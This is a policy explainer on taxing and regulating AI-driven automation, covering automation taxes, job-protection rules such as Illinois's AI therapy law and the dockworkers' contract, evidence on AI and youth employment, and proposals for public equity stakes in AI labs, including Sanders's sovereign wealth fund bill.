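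*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) rejects any tax on machines that replace workers. In its main simulation, the tax does more harm by reducing investment than good by helping unskilled workers. Society does better if the government cuts taxes on unskilled wages and, above all, on consumption.

### Lost customers

A company that replaces its staff also removes some of other companies' customers. This is a side effect of the kind that the production efficiency theorem rules out, and Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, use it to justify a tax on each automated task. If automating one task destroys L dollars of spending, spread evenly over n competing companies, the best tax is

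L(1 − 1/n)

Suppose one of ten companies replaces workers with machines, and the ten lose $1,000 in sales because those workers spend less. The company that automates loses only $100 of that, so it will go ahead if it saves $500 on wages, even though the ten together lose $1,000. A $900 tax makes it bear the whole loss.

The argument depends on lost wages reducing total spending. The reduction may be small, because the company's owners can spend or invest the savings, its customers may pay lower prices, and a central bank can cut interest rates when demand is weak. The tax office would also have to observe how much each company automates. Falk and Tsoukalas admit this is difficult, although records of AI purchases may make it easier.

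### How American taxes favour machines

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) found that the US tax system strongly favours machines over workers. According to Brown's summary of the research for MIT, labour was taxed at an average rate of 25% over several decades, while the rate on equipment and software was about 10% before the 2017 tax reform and 5% after it. Equal treatment of workers and machines would be a sensible aim if this bias did not already exist.

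A company can therefore save money by using a machine that costs the country more than the worker it replaces. Suppose a worker takes home $60,000 a year, which is also what her time would be worth in another job. A machine that does the same work costs $70,000 a year to build, run and finance. For simplicity, the 25% and 5% rates apply to the company's whole cost.

| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
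| Cost to society | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| Tax | $20,000 | $3,684 |
| Cost to the company | $80,000 | $73,684 |

The company saves $6,316 by buying the machine, while the government loses $16,316 in tax, so the country is $10,000 worse off. If the worker cannot find another job, the loss is larger. Either an extra tax of just over $6,316 on the machine or a cut in the labour tax rate to about 18.5% would change the company's decision. But if the machine cost only $50,000, the country would gain from it, and a tax high enough to stop the purchase would waste $10,000 a year.

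Acemoglu and colleagues prefer correcting the tax rates on labour and capital to adding a special tax on automation. They estimate that the best combination of rates would raise employment by 4.02% and remove the excess automation on its own. If that is politically impossible, smaller reforms could still raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%. An automation tax would also help in that case, because automation that is barely worthwhile for companies adds little to productivity but still displaces workers.

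These estimates describe the 2010s, and Congress has changed the rules since. The 2017 reform let companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. This deduction, called bonus depreciation, began to shrink in 2023, but Congress restored it permanently in July 2025. A company that spends $100,000 on a machine now saves $21,000 in profits tax straight away, and the government later takes 21% of what the machine earns. In effect, the government pays for a fifth of the machine and receives a fifth of the return, so it gains nothing from a machine that only just pays for itself. If the company also borrows the money and deducts the interest, the effective tax rate can be negative.

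A company that pays for AI by the token deducts the bill just as it deducts wages, so the profits tax favours neither. AI's remaining tax advantage comes from the payroll and income taxes on a worker's pay, and from any savings the AI provider passes on from tax deductions for the data centre.

The Washington technology think tank ITIF (2020) disputed the economists' comparison of tax rates and argued that heavier taxes on machinery would slow wage growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects to the example of supermarket self-checkout, arguing that workers freed from the tills can do other useful things. The critics are right that a general tax on equipment would also fall on tools that make workers more productive, such as a nurse's scanner. A tax on automation alone would avoid this, but only if lawmakers could define which machines it covers.

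### What counts as an automating machine?

*On Robot Revolution and Taxation* (Marwala, 2018) argues that it is hard to know what a robot is, and concludes that taxing robots is the same as raising corporate tax. The wage studies that Costinot and Werning rely on count machines that are "automatically controlled, reprogrammable, and multipurpose". That definition covers a welding arm in a car factory but leaves out self-checkout tills, payroll software and chatbots. If a tax law used it, companies could avoid the tax by buying machines that do only one job.

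Economists can instead define robots by their effect. Guerreiro and colleagues include anything that replaces routine workers and helps non-routine ones. A tax inspector could not apply this definition, because the same AI subscription may help one accounting firm serve more clients and allow another to dismiss two of its staff. A tax based on dismissals would miss a new firm that never hired accountants and penalise an old one that shrank because it lost clients. Representative Casar's workforce-cost test for open-weight models has the same problem.

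South Korea avoided having to define a robot by changing an existing subsidy, which already had rules for which equipment qualified. Companies could subtract part of the cost of automation equipment from their tax bills, and in 2017 the government decided to reduce this credit. According to reports at the time, the credit was worth 3% to 7% of the investment, depending on the company's size, and the cut was at most two percentage points. Companies that bought robots still received a subsidy, although newspapers called the change the world's first robot tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an evaluation suggesting that the policy may be a cost-effective way to create jobs. The European Union considered a robot tax at about the same time but did not adopt one.

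Copying South Korea would be harder in the United States, where the immediate deduction covers most business equipment, including tractors and hospital scanners. Congress would have to decide which purchases to exclude.

### If wages become a small part of income

A robot tax that works by raising workers' wages has no purpose once machines have taken all those workers' jobs. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the best tax rate is zero when no routine workers are left. The remaining argument for the tax is Gates's worry about lost revenue, which Guerreiro and colleagues dismiss because automation in their model makes the economy richer and raises total tax revenue.

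Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, show that higher revenue may not be enough to stop deficits from growing. They modelled the 27 EU countries, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education. In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but the deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of output because public services expand with demand and income shifts to lightly taxed capital. If governments held services at their present level, the deficit would instead fall by 1.5 points. That improvement can disappear if foreigners own the machines, since profits paid abroad escape the country's consumption tax and possibly its capital tax. This is a particular concern for countries that buy their AI from American labs.

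Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, ask what a government should tax if machines can do virtually all valuable work. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no input into the paper.) They would first shift taxes from labour to consumption. Someone who lives on AI dividends would then pay tax when she spends them, while the machines could keep producing. In a shorter article, Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to AI itself, arguing that a government should distinguish final services, such as a chatbot used for fun, from AI that businesses use to produce other things.

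When a few people own most of the machines, a consumption tax can take decades to reach much of their income, because billionaires can put off spending it. Poor households spend nearly all their income, so they pay the tax on it right away. A government could more than repay most of them by dividing the revenue equally among everyone, but it would still wait a long time for the tax from billionaires.

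Korinek and Lockwood do eventually arrive at a tax on machines, for an economy in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of the resources themselves, for example to build more computing power. People would consume only a small part of what the economy produced, so a tax on their consumption might raise too little. They compare the problem to harvesting a forest, where cutting more today leaves less to grow for tomorrow, and find that the best tax depends on how heavily people discount the future. In the simplest textbook version, the best annual harvest is a share of the stock equal to the discount rate, so at a discount rate of 2% the government would take 2% of the AI systems' resources each year.

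## Can a government forbid or limit the automation of jobs?

A company can pay an automation tax and still replace its workers, while a direct restriction prevents or at least slows the replacement. American governments have broad legal authority to impose such restrictions. States license professions, Congress can regulate almost any work that affects trade between states, and judges rarely strike down an economic rule that has a plausible purpose. In 1955 the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription, even though the Court accepted that the requirement might often be needless and wasteful.

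The United States has no national law that limits replacing workers with AI. Most existing rules cover only one occupation, state or contract.

| Tool | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a task for licensed people | Illinois's law on AI therapy | In force since August 2025 |
| Require a human to be present | California bills for a safety operator in heavy driverless trucks | Vetoed in 2023 and 2024 |
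| Restrict dismissals | Chinese rulings on workers replaced by AI | Courts have sided with workers |
| Require notice of AI layoffs | California's SB 951 | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
| Back union contracts that limit machines | East and Gulf Coast dockworkers' contract | In force until 30 September 2030 |

### Keeping a person in the job

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. A therapist may use AI to schedule appointments, handle bills and keep records, but she needs the client's written consent to use it with recorded or transcribed sessions. She may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own, write treatment plans without her review, or detect emotions. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

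The Illinois act's stated purpose is to protect consumers from unqualified providers. A description quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) also gives the aim of "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers".

Licensing is a convenient way to limit automation because the state already has a register of who may do the work and a department that punishes violations. It does not protect copywriters or call-centre staff, who need no licence. The Illinois act exempts self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy, and it leaves unclear whether a general chatbot breaks the law when a user talks to it about his depression.

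Other rules allow automation but require a person to be present. Federal aviation rules require at least two pilots on an airliner, however much of the flying the autopilot does. California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a human safety operator on heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Such a requirement removes most of the financial reason to automate, because the trucking company still pays someone to sit in the cab.

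In 2026 California instead adopted rules that let companies seek permits to test and deploy driverless heavy trucks. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued the state's motor vehicle department in August, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). The department had already begun approving tests, and the truck developers Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to receive approval, Lockridge (2026) reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the union's approach "obstructionist" in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026).

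A law can also require a person to make the final decision. Since 2018 the EU's data protection law has limited when software alone can make decisions that seriously affect people, such as refusing a loan. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) describes a California bill that would apply the same idea to dismissals. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, partly because he considered its notice requirement too burdensome. Such rules protect the job of the person who signs off on a decision, but not the jobs of the staff who used to prepare the file. If the reviewer has thirty seconds for each case, she will probably approve whatever the software recommends.

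### Restricting dismissals

An American employer can generally dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, including automation. Chinese law instead requires the employer to have a recognised ground. One such ground is a major change in circumstances that makes the employment contract impossible to carry out, but the employer must first try to agree with the worker on a different job or different terms.

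Chinese courts have sided with workers whom companies replaced with AI (Pak, 2026, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*). In a widely reported case, a Hangzhou court ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed an employee after automating his job. Earlier rulings do not formally bind other Chinese courts, so the position could still change. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in May 2026 that it was working on "comprehensive legislation" on AI, according to *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls* (Zhang, 2026).

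None of this stops a Chinese company from automating. It can move the worker to another post, or dismiss him unlawfully and pay double the normal severance, or two months' wages for each year of service. China's labour law has a separate procedure for mass layoffs and lists major technological innovation as a valid reason. A company that cuts at least 20 people, or a tenth of its staff, may therefore have a better legal argument than one that replaces a single employee, provided it first tries to change the workers' contracts and consults the workers or their union.

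French law explicitly accepts technological change as a reason for dismissal. The employer must first try to retrain the worker and find her another job in the company.

### Making companies report AI layoffs

Several American states have chosen to collect information first. In Congress, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. House members introduced a version in June 2026, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), but Congress has passed neither bill.

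California already requires 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Under SB 951, if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the cuts, the employer must also state in the notice which job functions it will automate. The state will publish quarterly totals.

The bill was originally much stronger, according to the successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). It required 90 days' notice, gave workers at larger companies first claim on other vacancies, and barred those companies from dismissing them without good cause during the notice period. It also required companies to report when they stopped hiring because of AI. Legislators removed all of these provisions before the bill passed.

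New York's experience suggests that reporting rules may produce little information. The state added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025, and Giella reports that a year later no employer had cited AI on a notice. Yet Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts nationwide, found that employers had blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025.

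Both counts depend on what employers choose to say. A chief executive may want investors to believe that AI is cutting costs, even if the real problem is weak sales, but the same company has no reason to tell a labour department so. An employment lawyer told Giella that New York's question would remain "a checkbox" until the state explained what counts and whether employers must answer. Connecticut began requiring similar disclosures in October 2026.

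### The dockworkers' contract

The most detailed American limits on automation come from a private contract covering dockworkers at about 35 ports on the East and Gulf Coasts. The dockworkers won a 62% pay rise over six years after a three-day strike in October 2024, then threatened to strike again over automation. Their *Master Contract* with USMX, the employers' association, bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, as well as terminals and container-handling equipment that are "devoid of human interaction".

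For other technology, the employer must negotiate staffing before it buys the equipment:

1. The employer notifies the union, and the two sides at the port have 120 days to agree.
2. If they fail, a committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle the dispute.
3. If the committee fails too, the case goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator's decision is final.

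The union can therefore delay a machine by about six months and influence how many people work with it, but it cannot veto the machine outright. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, dockworkers are allowed to stop work.

The contract allows employers to keep adding semi-automated cranes. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers promised one extra job for each such crane, which still leaves fewer jobs than conventional cranes would provide. In New Jersey the new workers will maintain the equipment instead of operating it. Dockworkers also receive a share of "container royalties", a charge per ton of cargo that the union first negotiated in 1960 to compensate for work lost to shipping containers.

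West Coast dockworkers, by contrast, agreed to a contract that forbids their union from interfering with the employers' right to use "labor-saving devices", as quoted in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025). A terminal in Long Beach moves containers with driverless trucks and cranes.

The federal government influenced the East Coast deal but did not write its terms. President Biden declined to use a 1947 law that lets a president ask a court to suspend a strike. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly supported the union against automation, and its leader gave him "full credit" for the result. Few other workers could win similar terms. Dockworkers can shut down much of a country's trade in a day, while only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States even belong to a union.

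### What a long-lived ban costs

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. The state cited the risk of fire, although drivers in nearly every other state now fill their own tanks. Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 and relaxed it in 2023.

The economists Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo estimated in 2000 that the two bans had raised prices by a few cents a gallon. New Jersey drivers buy roughly four billion gallons a year, so each extra cent costs them about $40 million a year. The number of jobs saved is harder to estimate because a self-service station still needs a cashier. If the ban added four cents to the price and saved 10,000 jobs, drivers would be paying $16,000 a year for each job. Many seem happy to pay, and polls have repeatedly found that most residents want to keep the ban, which also spares them from getting out of the car in bad weather.

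A similar rule for AI could cost much more. A petrol attendant adds a small amount to the price of fuel that customers buy anyway, whereas AI might eventually do most of the work in an insurance office.

### Is AI reducing employment?

By late 2026, economists had found no general fall in American employment caused by AI. They had found signs that young people were having more trouble getting certain office jobs, but disagreed about the cause.

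*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, using payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%.

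Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups, compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. The shortfall arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with those tasks.

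The 19% is the gap in employment between two groups of occupations, not the share of young people who lost work. If a graduate becomes an electrician because she cannot find a programming job, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, so the gap widens even though she has a job. Total employment in her age group fell by only about 2% in the sample, while employment in every older group rose.

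Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes expensive borrowing a less convincing explanation.

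In a Cleveland Fed study, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they were not losing jobs faster.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. It finds no significant rise in recent graduates' relative unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. This is consistent with the payroll findings, since a graduate who takes a less suitable job is not unemployed. The survey may also include too few young people in each occupation to detect a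 modest change.

Data from employers are also mixed. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) cites résumé data on firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI. Junior employment at those firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023, again through slower hiring. But *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) analyses government data on workplaces up to early 2026 and finds no larger job losses in exposed industries than in comparable ones. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

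Remote work is the main rival explanation. Many jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and employers may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely see. *Execution and Evaluation* describes research in which the apparent effect of AI on hiring almost disappears after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment and still found the gap.

If AI does mainly reduce hiring, most of the restrictions target the wrong decision, because they regulate dismissals. A dismissal rule does not help people who were never hired, and it may even hurt them by making companies more cautious about hiring anyone they cannot easily dismiss. California's reporting law does not cover reduced hiring either, because legislators removed the requirement to report hiring freezes.

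### Are limits worth their cost?

People who lose a job often need years to recover. A 1993 study found that experienced Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs still earned about 25% less several years later. Slowing automation would let more workers retire or retrain before their jobs disappeared.

A government could instead allow automation and support the workers who lose their jobs. Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would extend unemployment benefits from the usual maximum of 26 weeks to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). This would reduce output less than keeping people in work that machines can do, but a year of benefits would not make up for a permanent fall in earnings. If a government does limit automation in order to delay it, the limit should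 have an end date, which New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol lacks.

Limits on automation can also give workers bargaining power. Dockworkers used their ability to block machines to win higher wages and a share of the cargo charges. Critics reply that shippers and their customers pay for this, and that workers with less power get nothing. A legislature could spread the benefit by requiring companies to negotiate with their staff before introducing AI, although staff without a union would still have little leverage.

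Supporters of limits on automation argue that a human should remain responsible for tasks where errors are serious. A therapist who harms a patient can lose her licence and livelihood, which gives her a reason to be careful that software does not have. But if an AI system makes fewer mistakes than the average professional, requiring a human leaves patients worse off, and some people who cannot afford a therapist will get no help at all. The argument for human control therefore supports rules on particular tasks for as long as people perform them better or more accountably, but not the protection of jobs that a machine can do safely.

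The economic cost of a ban grows as machines improve. Suppose a worker's time is worth $60,000 a year in another job and a machine can do her present work for $20,000. A ban wastes the $40,000 difference each year, whereas a company facing a $10,000 automation tax would still install the machine. Supporters of limits answer that the worker may not find another job at $60,000, so the waste is smaller. That is true of some workers, especially in a recession, but it justifies a permanent ban only if it remains true forever.

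Many limits also protect people who already have jobs at the expense of those who want one. Licensing is partly an exception, because clinics in Illinois must hire new therapists to treat more patients. But newcomers need years of training to qualify for a license.

### Why the labs barely feel these rules

Most of these rules bind the employer that uses AI, such as a clinic, a trucking company or a port. A lab sells the same model to thousands of businesses and often cannot tell whether a customer is using it to help workers or replace them, whereas a labour inspector can visit the workplace and ask.

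The lab also has much less money at stake in each job than the employer does. Suppose an insurer could replace a clerk paid $80,000 a year with AI that costs $5,000 a year. If the law forbids the replacement, the insurer gives up $75,000 in annual savings, while the lab loses at most $5,000 in annual sales. The lab may lose nothing if the insurer buys the AI to help the clerk work faster. Only limits across many occupations would seriously hurt a company like Anthropic, which needs rapid sales growth to pay for the computing power it has ordered.

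Illinois's therapy law could apply to a lab directly. It bars any "individual, corporation, or entity" from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy, so a lab that advertised its chatbot as a therapist in Illinois would risk a fine. The lab could avoid most of that risk by changing its advertising, and it could still train more capable models.

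## Could a government take shares in the labs?

A government that owned shares in a lab could make money from them even while the lab had no profit to tax, and could gain some say over what the lab does. In 2026 both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, supported giving the American public part ownership of the leading AI companies, but they had very different plans.

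A government can get shares in four ways:

| Route | What the company gets | Example | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy them | The market price | Pentagon stake in the mining company MP Materials | Did Congress authorise the purchase? |
| Demand them in return for aid or a permit | Money or permission | Intel, US Steel | Can officials attach this condition? |
| Accept them as a gift | Perhaps goodwill | OpenAI's suggested 5% stake | Who can accept the shares and spend the proceeds? |
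| Require them by law | Nothing | Sanders's bill | Is this a tax or a taking? |

Buying a large stake would be very expensive. At Anthropic's listing valuation, 5% would cost $75 billion.

### The stakes Washington already holds

Trump's second administration has taken stakes in more than twenty companies, according to the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. The best known is the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the administration converted $8.9 billion of promised federal funding into 9.9% of Intel's shares and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

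The government got almost the reverse from US Steel. It allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company in June 2025 only in return for a "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions. The president can stop US Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad, but the share pays no dividends.

The Pentagon has bought 15% of MP Materials for $400 million and announced a $1 billion investment in a missile business owned by L3Harris. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, concludes that its purchases are probably unlawful. The Pentagon has never published a clear legal justification, but officials have pointed to two possible sources of authority:

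- The Defense Production Act lets the president "make provision" for purchases that national defence requires. He must first certify a shortage that industry will not fix in time and notify Congress, which must authorise spending above $50 million. Trump does not appear to have taken these steps or formally waived them.
- The Industrial Base Fund pays for projects that strengthen defence suppliers. In December 2025 Congress listed the ways the Pentagon could spend this money, and buying shares was not among them.

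The White House asked Congress for explicit authority to buy stakes but did not get it. A defence bill that the Senate passed in 2026 would grant that authority to one Pentagon office but limit how much it could invest and in which fields.

Few people can challenge these deals in court. The company that receives the money has no reason to sue, and outsiders usually cannot show that the deal harmed them. Press suggests that a rival contractor might succeed by arguing that the Pentagon cannot judge bids fairly when it owns part of one bidder.

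The rescue of the insurer AIG in 2008 shows how hard it can be for a company's investors to challenge a government stake in court. The Federal Reserve demanded almost 80% of AIG in return for an $85 billion loan. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would otherwise have gone bankrupt. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017, holding that the claim belonged to the company, which had chosen not to sue. Investors in a lab might likewise be unable to challenge a stake that its board accepted under pressure.

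### What Sanders's bill would do

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would require large AI companies to give half their shares to a state-owned investment fund.

The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. That would include Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft as well as the labs, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and would owe shares only in that part. Google would therefore have three months to separate its AI models from the search engine that uses them. The breakup of AT&T in the 1980s took almost two years after the company and the US government had agreed on it.

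Each company would pay by creating new shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, or $1,000 in total, and issues 100 more to the public fund for nothing. The company is still worth $1,000, but it now has 200 shares worth $5 each. The existing owners still have their 100 shares, but these now make up only half the company and are worth $500. This is called dilution. If the fund had instead paid $1,000 for the new shares, the company would be worth $2,000, and the existing owners' shares would still be worth $1,000, though they would carry only half the votes.

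Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose the company in the example raises $100 from a new investor. The company is now worth $1,100, of which the fund owns $550 and the investor $100. The original owners are left with $450, down from $500. They lose $50 for every $100 the company raises, unless it invests the money very profitably. This would be a serious problem for labs, which need to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing power.

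The fund would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes. With half the total, the commission could block any shareholder decision that needs a majority, and would need only a little support from other shareholders to pass one.

The commission would also put its representatives on each company's board. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

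The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve. However, the Supreme Court has recently weakened similar protections against dismissal at other agencies, so a president might be able to replace commissioners who voted against his wishes.

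### Where the money would come from

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments and services such as health care. That would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for every American.

It is unclear how the fund would find so much cash. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026) points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares, which would shrink its stake. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the fund could also borrow against its shares. But it would then owe interest, and it could lose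 heavily if AI companies fell in value.

Supporters cite the public wealth funds of Alaska and Norway. Alaska's fund holds more than $89 billion and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025, down from $3,284 in 2022. The Cato Institute objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from oil and minerals that the state already owned or controlled, not by taking shares from private companies.

Norway's fund also invests differently, paying the market price for small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, and it generally cannot hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them. Congress could copy this by taxing AI companies or their owners in cash and buying shares across the whole economy. The public would then gain if AI made other businesses more profitable, and would lose less if the labs failed. But it would have little control over the labs, and gaining such control is one of Sanders's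 main aims.

### A tax or a taking?

The law professor Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that the bill violates the Constitution's Takings Clause because shares are property and the bill would take half the ownership of each company without compensation. Somin thinks it makes no difference that Sanders calls this a tax, because otherwise the government could take over a house and call that a tax payable in land-use rights.

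How a court would apply the clause depends on what it thinks the government is doing:

- **Seizing property.** The government must pay even if it takes very little. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken property by making a landlord accept cable-television equipment on her roof. In 2015 it applied the same principle to raisins that farmers had to hand over under a federal programme to support prices.
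- **Regulating property.** When a rule only lowers the value of property, judges usually weigh the owner's loss, her reasonable expectations when she invested, and the nature of the government's action. A rule that makes a lab publish trade secrets is more vulnerable than most, as Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, warns. xAI has sued California over a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data.
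- **Taxing.** A general duty to pay money is not normally a taking, even at rates as high as those of the wartime excess profits tax.

The best reply to Somin comes from the article that inspired the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025). Congress has broad power to tax, and a tax does not have to be in cash. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tenth of oyster packers' empty shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The Court reasoned that if Maryland could demand the value of the shells, it could demand the shells themselves. *Sharing the Algorithm* adds that issuing new shares only dilutes the old ones, which stay with their owners.

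But the Supreme Court read the oyster case narrowly in its 2015 raisin decision. The oysters had belonged to Maryland before anyone harvested them, whereas the raisins belonged to the farmers. Sanders's bill calls AI "a public resource" because companies trained their models on humanity's writing and art, which might make the labs look more like the oyster packers. But the government never owned that writing and art.

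*Sharing the Algorithm* quotes three features that the law professor Glogower (2024) uses to tell a tax from a taking. A tax usually falls on a broad group, does not single out a particular piece of property, and pays for general public purposes. Sanders's levy looks like a tax in that it would apply to every company above a revenue threshold, although that group is fairly small. But companies would have to hand over particular property, their own shares, which looks more like a taking. The money would go into a dedicated fund, but Congress could spend it on almost anything that raised living standards.

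Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the main obstacle is that shares may not be fungible (interchangeable, like dollar bills). Listed shares are easy to exchange for cash, but no court has decided whether that makes them fungible. Shares in a private company are harder to sell and value.

It is also unclear whether the government must first say how many dollars a company owes. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that a county could sell a woman's home to collect about $15,000 in taxes and charges, but could not keep the remaining $25,000 from the sale. Sanders's bill demands half of each company without stating a debt, so a court could not check whether the government had taken too much. Congress could reduce this problem by charging a dollar amount and letting companies pay it in shares at the market price.

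Even a genuine tax could break another constitutional rule. Congress must divide a "direct tax" among the states by population, and TaxProf Blog's *Schizer & Calabresi* describes research arguing that wealth taxes are direct taxes. California, with about 12% of the population, could then supply only about 12% of the revenue, even though several of the largest AI companies are there. To avoid this, Sanders calls his levy an excise, a tax on an activity, which needs no such division. *Taxation and the Constitution, Reconsidered* supports a broad reading of "excise", but *Sharing the Algorithm* concedes that a levy of this kind would probably have much the same economic effect as a property tax.

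The present Supreme Court would probably agree with Somin, because eight of the nine justices in the raisin case found a taking and the bill demands much more. If the Court found that the bill was a taking, the government would owe $7 trillion on Sanders's own estimate, more than a year of federal revenue. A levy of 1% or 2%, set in dollars and payable in cash or shares, would have a better chance of being upheld.

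### Support and opposition from both parties

Trump and OpenAI prefer voluntary stakes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, privately suggested government ownership to administration officials before Sanders announced his plan, according to Fortune. In June 2026 Trump said he wanted to meet the heads of AI companies to discuss giving Americans a stake. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred shares to cash payments.

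In early July OpenAI proposed giving the government 5% of its shares if other labs did the same. The stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's valuation in March, according to reporting quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). The talks were still very preliminary, and Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining.

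Anthropic has supported national wealth funds with stakes in AI, as well as investment accounts for everyone. OpenAI also wants a public wealth fund, and one option under discussion was to put shares into "Trump accounts", the government's investment accounts for children. Trump could not distribute the shares' proceeds from the Treasury on his own, because the Constitution requires Congress to approve such spending.

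Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the voluntary approach corruption, saying companies would trade shares for weaker regulation. They also expect the shares to carry no voting rights. Somin objects to Trump's approach too, but finds it less obviously unconstitutional than Sanders's. He asks progressives whether they really want someone like Trump to control the AI industry.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "straight-up taking of property" on a podcast, according to Rude Vulture, but said he sympathized with the thinking behind it. He is more worried about government control. In a post quoted by NewsX, he wrote that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency should worry even more about "Central Government AI", because a state could use it for censorship and surveillance. Half the votes and seats on every board might give the government that power, though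 a small stake without votes would not.

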